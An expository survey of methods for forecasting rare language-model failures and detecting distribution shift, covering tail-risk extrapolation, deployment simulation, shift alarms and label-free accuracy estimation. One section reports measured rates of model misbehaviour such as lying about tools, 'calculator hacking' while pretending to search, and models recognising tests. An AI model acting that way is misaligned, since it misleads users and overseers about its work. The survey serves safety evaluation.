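A test without any failures is more informative if each result is a number rather than a pass or fail. For a language model, the number can be how often a question gets a harmful answer, because the model's answers vary and a question that usually gets a safe answer may get a harmful one once in a thousand tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

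Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least that high.
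3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the score that one query in n will reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions is close to this shape.

Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries puts the one-in-100 query at p = 0.1% and the one-in-1,000 query at p = 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries cuts −log p by another third, to 3.07 and then 2.05. The forecast is therefore p = 4.6% for the one-in-10,000 query and 13% for the one-in-100,000 query, although no test query had a p much above 1%.

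Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other forecasts must have been far outside that range. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

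*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states the two assumptions on which the forecast depends. The tail has to stay straight up to deployment scale, and the test has to include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. The second assumption is harder to check. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common inputs is only weakly related to its behaviour on these rare ones, no forecast based on the common inputs can work.

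Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. They propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Both experiments were artificial (a password game and a small grid world with traps), so it is uncertain how well the training would work for serious failures in a deployed system.

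Estimating small probabilities also takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can express the same harmful information in many ways. Angell's team instead sampled answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This method requires access to the model's internals. They also found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording is a poor way to predict what happens when users choose their own.

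A precise estimate can still describe the wrong inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of rare behaviours, such as extremely long answers, using prompts that they generate mathematically from another model's vocabulary. They test every model on the same distribution of prompts, which makes comparisons fair, but no user writes such prompts. They therefore describe their probabilities as reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviours occur in deployment.

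### Replaying real conversations before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is its forecast rate. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations in the same way and compares the actual rates with the forecasts.

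The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after the model's release but finalized them before looking at the real outcomes. The table gives four of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for previous model, GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
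|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The simulation predicted the rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it forecast a fall in calculator hacking, which became three times as common, so that forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

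The method was better at predicting changes than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual tests got 7 right. But it was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know in advance which behaviours those will be.

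Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from changes in the inputs. They had GPT-5.4 answer users' messages from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between these two simulations comes from changes in the conversations, while a difference between the first simulation and the real rates comes from imperfect simulation. Most of the large errors came from imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

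This is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar, successive releases only months apart. Forecasts from older conversations were worse, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In a companion study of WildChat, OpenAI found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That may be accurate enough for an outside auditor to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to confirm a small improvement.

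Real conversations have another advantage, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost all the transcripts from traditional evaluations. Agents that edit files or search the web are harder to simulate realistically, since a new model's actions can lead to results that the old session doesn't contain. OpenAI had another model invent those results. When the inventing model could consult the original session, the code and records of past results, a judge shown a real and a simulated session picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% that a perfect simulation would score. Without these aids, the judge picked it 11.6% of the time.

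Even a large audit can miss rare failures. The team audited about 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release and calculated that it could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that affected more than 0.003% of conversations. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. If the audit were certain to detect even a single case, the rule of three would lower the limit to about 0.0004%. In its announcement, OpenAI puts the limit for the simulation at about one in 200,000 messages and says the method complements adversarial testing but doesn't replace it.

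A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, much as in stratified sampling. Oversampling won't help if the failure depends on a feature that nobody was using when the sampled conversations took place.

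## Alarms for changed inputs, from "Failing Loudly" to hospital records

New kinds of input can appear after testing ends, and few organisations can afford to label a fresh random sample each week. A shift alarm is cheaper because it compares new inputs with old ones without labels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested which kinds of alarm detect a change from the fewest new inputs.

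### How a shift alarm works

The alarm needs a batch of old inputs and a batch of new ones, and works in three steps:

1. Reduce each input to a few numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and comparing so many takes a lot of data. One possible reduction is the ten scores that a classifier gives the image, one for each category.
2. Compare the old and new values of each number with a two-sample test.
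3. Correct for the number of tests, and raise the alarm if any result is still significant.

Rabanser's team mostly used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F_old(z) be the share of old values that are at most z, and F_new(z) the same share for new values. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

Hospital A's mammogram classifier gives each scan a score for cancer. Suppose the hospital compares the 1,000 held-out scans with 100 new ones, of which 50 score 0.01, 35 score 0.10 and 15 score 0.80.

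| Score z | Old scans scoring at most z | New scans scoring at most z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 91% | 85% | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Here Z is 0.20. If n old and m new values came from the same distribution, Z would exceed

√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

with a probability of about α, or less when many values are tied, as they are here. For α = 5%, the limit is 0.14, so the alarm goes off. With only ten new scans, the limit would be 0.43, and the same gap would not trigger it.

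A classifier with ten categories produces ten scores per input, so it needs ten tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each of the ten has to be significant at the 0.5% level. This raises the limit for 100 new scans to 0.18, so a gap of 0.16 would no longer trigger the alarm, though a gap of 0.20 still would. The correction is conservative, but it is valid whether or not the tests are independent.

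### Why the classifier's own scores worked best

Rabanser's team ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They created shifts by adding noise to test images, rotating and zooming them, removing images of one category, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the images concerned. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected, averaged over five random splits of the data.

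| What the test compared | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The 32 combinations of pixels that vary most | 15% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| 32 numbers from an untrained neural network | 16% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| The classifier's ten scores | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's chosen category only | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The classifier's scores did best at every sample size. Earlier work by Lipton and others had explained why they should reveal label shift. Write C_ij for the share of inputs of category j that the classifier puts in category i. The share of all inputs that it puts in category i is then

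Σ_j C_ij × Q(Y = j).

If the matrix C is invertible, two different mixes of labels can't produce the same mix of predictions. For example, Hospital A's classifier flags 72% of cancers and 2% of healthy scans, so if cancer frequency drops from 10% to 2%, the share of flagged scans drops from 9% to 3.4%.

That argument doesn't cover noise or rotation, which change how the images in each category look. The scores probably worked on those changes because training had taught the classifier to keep the details that distinguish the categories and discard many others. Having only ten tests to correct for may also have helped, but it can't be the main reason. With 100 or more images, raw pixels did at least as well as the 32 combinations of pixels, even though they required hundreds or thousands of tests. The team also tried a kernel two-sample test, which compares all the numbers at once, and were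 surprised that it did no better overall than many separate tests with a heavy correction.

Some shifts were much easier to detect than others. Using the classifier's scores, the alarm detected heavy noise 27% of the time with 20 images and every time with 10,000. It detected faint noise only 10% of the time even with 10,000 images, not far above the 5% rate of false alarms. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the alarm detected it 24% of the time with 50 images and 66% with 10,000. Such an alarm can therefore miss a new kind of input that makes up a small share of the total. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for flagging single unusual inputs may suit these cases better.

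### Training a second classifier to spot the difference

Another way to detect a shift is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. It trains on half of each batch and sorts the other half. If the inputs haven't changed, it should be right about half the time. With 100 images to sort, 61 correct answers would be enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

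This method needs more data, because the domain classifier has to learn the difference from the batches. In the same experiments, it detected 3% of shifts with 20 new images, 21% with 100 and 67% with 10,000. Its advantage is that it can show people what has changed, since the images it most confidently labels as new are the most typical of the shift.

This helped the team explain an unexpected alarm. MNIST's standard training and test sets are supposed to come from the same distribution, but the alarm detected a difference between them. Many of the images the domain classifier picked out were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A separate test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

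Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a shift is harmful by labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as new, then measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. The difference in the sixes was harmless by this test. In their experiments, the test required labels for between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the new images. However, it selects the most unusual inputs, so a low score is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of overall accuracy.

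### When an alarm misleads

An alarm can go off when accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose Hospital A starts seeing more women with obvious lumps and more women at very low risk. Of 1,000 new scans, 190 score 0.80 and 810 score 0.01, and each score still means the same chance of cancer as before. The largest gap between the old and new scores is 0.11, well above the limit of 0.06 for batches of this size. But the classifier makes 38 errors on the flagged scans and about 8 on the others, or 46 in total, exactly as before. The alarm is right that the patients have changed and says nothing about accuracy. (The hospital may still care, because false alarms have risen from 18 to 38.)

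Rabanser's team found a similar case in COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects taken from all sides. They trained a classifier on views from 0 to 175 degrees and tested it on views from 180 to 355 degrees. The alarm detected the change, but accuracy didn't fall.

Whether a harmless change sets off an alarm depends on what the alarm measures. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier's last layer computes the outputs as Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 internal numbers and W and b are fixed. Any change δ to h for which Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs the same. The team made such changes at three strengths in each classifier. An alarm based on h went off in all six cases, while one based on the outputs never did.

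The team also tried 30 visible changes to the images, such as blurring them or changing their brightness. The internal alarm detected 97% of these changes and the output alarm 52%. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted increases in the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. But a measure based on the internal numbers best predicted falls in AUC, so the right alarm depends on which kind of harm matters. Both classifiers were weak on these X-rays, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the internal and output alarms differed in the same way on two somewhat better classifiers.

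Concept shift causes the opposite problem, in which accuracy falls while the inputs look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model, trained before Covid vaccines, that predicts which patients will die. After vaccination, it would overestimate the risk. Suppose it flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to die, and 120 of them do, along with 20 of the 800 it clears. Its predictions are correct for 900 patients, or 90%. A year later, 1,000 similar patients arrive, but vaccination has cut deaths in both groups by three quarters, and their records don't mention vaccination. Now 30 flagged patients and 5 others die. Accuracy drops to 82.5%, and the share of flagged patients who die drops from 60% to 15%. The inputs and scores haven't changed, so the alarm goes off no more often than it would by chance.

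For the same reason, measuring performance can't replace checking inputs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used X-rays from the period when Covid emerged and found that performance alone was a poor indicator of whether the inputs had changed.

### An alarm meant only for harmful shift

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces an alarm called D3M that is supposed to stay silent when a shift does no harm. It relies on the fact that many different classifiers can fit the same training data. In the husky and wolf experiment, a snow detector and a wolf detector would agree on all 20 training photos but disagree about a husky in snow. When such classifiers disagree about a new input, at least one is wrong, and it could be the deployed one. Agreement among them all makes it more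 likely that the training data determine the answer.

D3M works as follows:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network gives each input a range of possible scores for each category instead of a single score. The average gives the deployed classifier's answer, and random draws from the range stand in for rival classifiers.
2. **Record the usual disagreement.** Take a random batch of m held-out inputs, draw 5,000 sets of answers, and find the set that differs most from the deployed classifier's answers. Its disagreement rate is φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ_i 1{answer k to input i ≠ deployed answer to input i}. Repeat this for 1,000 random batches.
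3. **Compare.** Calculate φ in the same way for m new inputs. For a false alarm rate of 10%, raise the alarm if φ is at or above the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

Unlike a standard two-sample test, D3M doesn't need the old data after the second step. This matters to hospitals that aren't allowed to keep patients' records on every machine that runs the classifier.

The table shows how often D3M detected three shifts that lowered accuracy, compared with a two-sample test on the classifier's scores.

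| Data | Fall in accuracy | Test on scores, 50 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | D3M, 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from new places | 11 points | 46% | 69% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, the rebuilt test set | 13 points | 12% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 5 points | 87% | 99% | 100% |

D3M beat the test on scores in all three cases, but it wasn't always the best method. Detectron, an earlier method, detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the shifts with 50 inputs. It needs the original training data and trains new rival classifiers at every check.

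D3M's detection rates are also somewhat inflated. The team chose its settings partly by how well they detected these same shifts, which a hospital waiting for an unknown shift can't do. One setting, the "temperature", controls how random the rival answers are, and raising it from 2 to 10 cut detection on CIFAR-10 from nearly 100% to 34%. The team also counted only runs in which false alarms on familiar data stayed below 10%, and continued until it had ten such runs.

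### D3M on hospital records

Nguyen's team also tested D3M on GEMINI, a database of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model that D3M monitored used about 900 facts about each patient, including laboratory results from the first 48 hours, to predict death within 14 days. The team trained this model on records up to mid-2017 and applied it to patients admitted from 2018 to 2021. Patients and treatments changed over those years, especially during the pandemic, but the model's performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, while several methods that measure only the distance between old and new data raised many.

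An alarm that never went off would also have done well on this test, so the team created a harmful shift too. They trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures of that group and patients over 85. As the share of older patients rose, the model performed worse and D3M raised the alarm more often. The other methods also detected this shift. About 0.8% of the younger patients had died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the oldest, so the two groups were very different. The two experiments show that D3M can ignore a gradual harmless change and detect a drastic harmful one. They don't test a gradual harmful change, which is harder to detect and may well be more common.

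The pandemic harmed some hospital models. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. An alarm that needs no labels found shifts linked to patients' demographics, the type of hospital, the source of admissions and laboratory tests. Retraining a model when the alarm went off improved its performance during the pandemic.

### What D3M assumes

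D3M's guarantees require that the right answer for each input stay the same, so they don't cover concept shift. In the vaccination example, rival models trained on the old records would still agree on which patients were in danger, and all would be wrong. The proofs also cover only classification into two categories with error-free labels.

Even without concept shift, "harmful" has a special meaning in the proofs. A shift counts as harmful if some classifier that fits the old data disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new inputs than on the old. The largest such increase is

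ξ = TV − 2η,

where TV is the total variation distance between the old and new inputs (0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they don't overlap). The term η is small if the rivals include one that nearly always agrees with the deployed classifier on old inputs and disagrees on new ones. A very flexible family of networks probably includes such a rival, so almost any shift would count as harmful, even if the deployed classifier handled it perfectly. The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers fewer harmless shifts than it appears to.

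The proofs also describe an ideal version of D3M that searches only among rivals that fit the old data. The working version draws rivals at random, and many fit badly. On CIFAR-10, the rivals that disagreed most classified about 55% of the training images correctly, while the deployed classifier got about 70% of held-out images right. Nguyen and colleagues liken the working version to a badly adjusted balance, which can still give a fair comparison because the same error affects both sides.

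Random draws from the last layer alone differed too little, with about 5% disagreement on both familiar and harmful inputs, so the team had D3M pick each rival answer at random, choosing likelier categories more often. The chance that such an answer differs from the classifier's top choice is roughly one minus the classifier's confidence. D3M may therefore work largely by detecting a fall in average confidence, and it could miss inputs on which the classifier is confidently wrong.

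### Why false alarms remain

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares authors with both *Failing Loudly* and the D3M study, tested how well alarms separate harmful from harmless shifts. It studied prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained models that classify the rows of a new table after reading some labelled examples from it. Its alarm, CALD, briefly retrains the network's last layers to keep its answers correct on a set of labelled old examples while changing its answers to the new batch. These goals conflict if the new inputs resemble the old ones. If they don't, the network can change its answers with little effect on the old examples, so an unusually low error on those examples triggers the alarm.

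The team used 14 shifts and called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which seven did. The table averages the published results separately over the seven harmful shifts and the other seven. CALD appears twice because the team tried it on two networks.

| Alarm | Harmful shifts: alarm raised | Harmless shifts: no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel two-sample test | 94% | 17% |
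| Two-sample test on the classifier's scores | 88% | 47% |
| Check of the classifier's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD, TabICL network | 95% | 57% |
| CALD, TabPFN network | 77% | 47% |

The kernel test detected most of the harmful shifts, but it also raised the alarm for most of the harmless ones. CALD did better with TabICL, though only modestly better than a simple confidence check. The team had also tuned CALD separately for each case, using data from the known shift. One of the "harmless" shifts increased accuracy by 9.4 points, and most of the older methods raised the alarm every time.

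No amount of tuning can remove the problem entirely. Let M be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the right answers stay the same, the change in its error rate is

R(Q) − R(P) = Q(M) − P(M),

so accuracy falls only if a larger share of inputs lands in M. An alarm without labels doesn't know where M is, and it can also react to changes among inputs that the classifier gets right.

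False alarms were also a problem for a system monitoring classifiers that screen text for safety. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) simulated 800 shifts, all of which eventually triggered an alarm. But 106 of these tests didn't count as successes, because an alarm also went off before the shift or in a comparison stream with no shift.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

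After an alarm, engineers need to know how much the shift harms the model's performance and what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes recreating the shift in old labeled data and measuring how well the model does on it.

To do this, engineers have to know where the shift came from. The paper's main example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming service. If recorded listening drops sharply, customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software that combines customer and listening records may have failed and filled in zeros, even though customers are as loyal as before. The inputs can look the same in both cases.

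Leest's team tried two existing ways to estimate performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, which assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport adjusts the old customers' recorded values to match the new data but keeps their labels, which assumes that the way values are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

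| What really happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to combine | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

The proposed method reproduces both changes. Engineers look for faults in the system's logs, such as a record of which rows failed to combine, and introduce the same faults into the labelled data. They then reweight the labelled rows so that the features unaffected by the faults match the new population, run the model and count its errors. To estimate how much repairing a fault would help, they rerun the test without it.

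Both changes matter for Hospital A's mammograms. Suppose the share of women with dense breasts rises from 20% to 60%, as at Hospital B, while a software fault starts blurring the images. The engineers blur their labelled scans the same way and find that the error rate rises from 15% to 25% on dense breasts and from 2% to 4% on the rest.

| | 20% dense breasts | 60% dense breasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 4.6% errors | 9.8% errors |
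| Blurred images | 8.2% errors | 16.6% errors |

Repairing the fault would have lowered the error rate by 3.6 percentage points among the old patients, but it lowers the rate by 6.8 points among the new ones. Engineers who tested the repair on the old patients would underestimate its benefit to the new patients by almost half.

Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding faults to real datasets. On 12 public datasets with added missing values, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 3.4 points when assuming no change, 2.6 with importance weighting and 1.7 with the new method. On the streaming data, the corresponding errors were 13.5, 4.9 and 3.0 points. These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which faults they had added. The method's estimates got worse when they added several faults at once and hid some of them from it.

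The team also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring for the streaming service, with five faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, many rows were missing customer profiles, but restoring them would have helped little. Correcting an error in how the system recorded payment types would have helped more. A dashboard that ranked faults by how many rows they affected could easily have put the profiles first. In week 12, the method showed that updating some outdated listening data would slightly lower the F1 score.

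The method missed the sharp drop in performance in week 8. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled since the week before, and the drop would have happened even without the added faults. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. Reweighting assumes that customers with the same recorded features are as likely to cancel as before, so it can't account for a change in that likelihood. Because labels arrived 37 days late, the people running the service would have learned of the drop more than a month afterwards.

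## Estimating accuracy without labels: ten methods on 29 datasets

To recreate a shift on old labelled data, engineers must know what caused it. Other methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's outputs on new inputs, even when the cause is unknown. They take little time or compute, but each relies on an assumption about the shift that engineers can't confirm from unlabelled inputs.

### The same scans with two different accuracies

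Suppose Hospital A's classifier processes 10,000 new scans, of which 340 score 0.80, 2,100 score 0.10 and 7,560 score 0.01. High scores have become rarer, and at least two explanations fit the scores exactly. The hospital may be seeing fewer suspicious scans, while a scan with a given score is still as likely to show cancer as before (covariate shift). Or cancer may have become rarer, while scans of cancers and of healthy breasts each look the same as before (label shift).

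| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among the 10,000 scans | 558 | 200 |
| Missed cancers | 286 | 56 |
| False alarms | 68 | 196 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80% | 42% |

If the hospital has only the scans and scores, it can't tell which column is correct. If its doctors have also changed what they count as cancer, the accuracy could be almost anything.

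Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without an assumption about the shift, even if they know the whole old distribution and exactly how often each kind of new input occurs. The assumption has to be strong enough to determine P(Y|X), the chance of each label for each new input. This is because a method that gave every classifier's true accuracy would also reveal the right answers. One could change a classifier's answer for one kind of input and see whether its accuracy went up.

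Leest and colleagues note that methods in this field commonly assume that P(Y|X) hasn't changed. Even that assumption is not enough to estimate accuracy on kinds of input absent from the old data, because there are no old labels for them.

### Average confidence and calibration

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the new inputs. Write c(x) for the confidence on input x. The estimate for n new inputs is

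(1/n) × Σ c(x).

On Hospital A's held-out scans, this gives (90 × 0.80 + 210 × 0.90 + 700 × 0.99)/1,000 = 95.4%, which is exactly right because the classifier is perfectly calibrated there. On the 10,000 new scans it gives 96.5%, which is correct under covariate shift but a percentage point too low under label shift.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so engineers use held-out data to correct their confidence scores. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them into confidences. This changes the confidences without changing which category the network chooses. If the raw outputs for two categories are 4 and 0, the confidence in the first is 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2.

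Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* whether such corrections survive a shift. They applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths each. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

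Average confidence can't differ from the true accuracy by more than the ECE, so an ECE of 0.18 means it could be off by up to 18 percentage points. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of the ECE over the 80 damaged test sets.

| Method | Median | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average over random parts of the network switched off (dropout) | 0.034 | 0.174 |
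| Average of ten separately trained networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling helped, but its calibration got much worse as the damage increased. Averaging the predictions of ten networks was the most robust method, and averaging five gave most of the benefit. When Ovadia's team showed non-digit images to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods still produced confident answers.

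Artificial damage may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 classifiers for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* and tested them on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue slides. For single classifiers, the most effective correction was set using held-out images plus photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. About one texture for every ten held-out images worked well. Adding the textures improved calibration on the shifted data in all eight tasks, but often made it worse on familiar data.

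Classifiers that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging three classifiers improved calibration further. When classifiers were averaged, though, the textures often made calibration worse, and it worked best to correct each classifier in the ordinary way before averaging. Methods designed for shifted data were not reliably better than simple ones. These results help an engineer choose a correction, but they don't show how well it will work on the next shift. Hospital A's classifier was perfectly calibrated before label shift, and its average confidence still became wrong afterward.

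### Thresholded confidence

Garg's team proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't require the confidence scores to be calibrated. It uses validation examples, which are labelled examples from the old source that the classifier didn't train on, and works in three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on the validation examples.
2. Find a cut-off such that the share of validation examples with confidence below it equals that error rate.
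3. Count the new inputs with confidence below the cut-off. Their share is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a classifier has a known accuracy of 90%, and 10% of the validation examples have a confidence below 0.70. The cut-off is then 0.70. If 25 of 100 new inputs fall below it, the estimated error rate is 25% and the estimated accuracy 75%. If the classifier is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.95 on the validation examples, average confidence would overestimate accuracy by 5 points even without a shift, while ATC would be right.

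ATC doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Some of the 25 inputs below the cut-off will be classified correctly, and some inputs above it will be misclassified. The estimate is right if these two groups are the same size. Step 2 makes them equal on the validation examples, and ATC relies on them staying equal after the shift.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier methods on images and text. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling. This version of ATC replaces the top confidence with Σ p log p, summed over the scores p for all categories, because that usually worked slightly better.

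| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, newly collected images | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| 17 groups of living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| The same 17 groups, kinds absent from training | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 groups of objects, kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was clearly better in every row, but its errors were largest when a familiar category contained unfamiliar kinds of things. That is when someone checking a deployed classifier would most need the estimate, and an error of 18 points could hide a serious failure.

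### Agreement between separately trained models

A third approach is to train several networks and measure how often they disagree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that, under one condition, the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate on average. The networks must also have the same design and training data and differ only in the randomness of training.

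The proof is short for two categories. If a share q of such networks put an input in category 0, two randomly chosen networks disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). The condition is that the networks are calibrated as a group, so a share q of all such inputs belong to category 0. A random network is wrong on one of these inputs if it chooses 0 and the label is 1, or the reverse, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.9, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 18%.

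Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the required calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when people most want the estimate, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels. In Garg's experiments, the disagreement rate was 6.2 points off on the new ImageNet images and 17.9 points off on product reviews.

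Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without calibrated networks. As the replication of ImageNet showed, accuracy on new data often follows accuracy on old data along a straight line on the probit scale, but fitting that line takes new labels. Baek's team measured how often pairs of networks agree on the old data and on the new data. These points also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. The method therefore fits

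Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b

without any labels from the new data, and then uses the same a and b to convert a network's old accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy.

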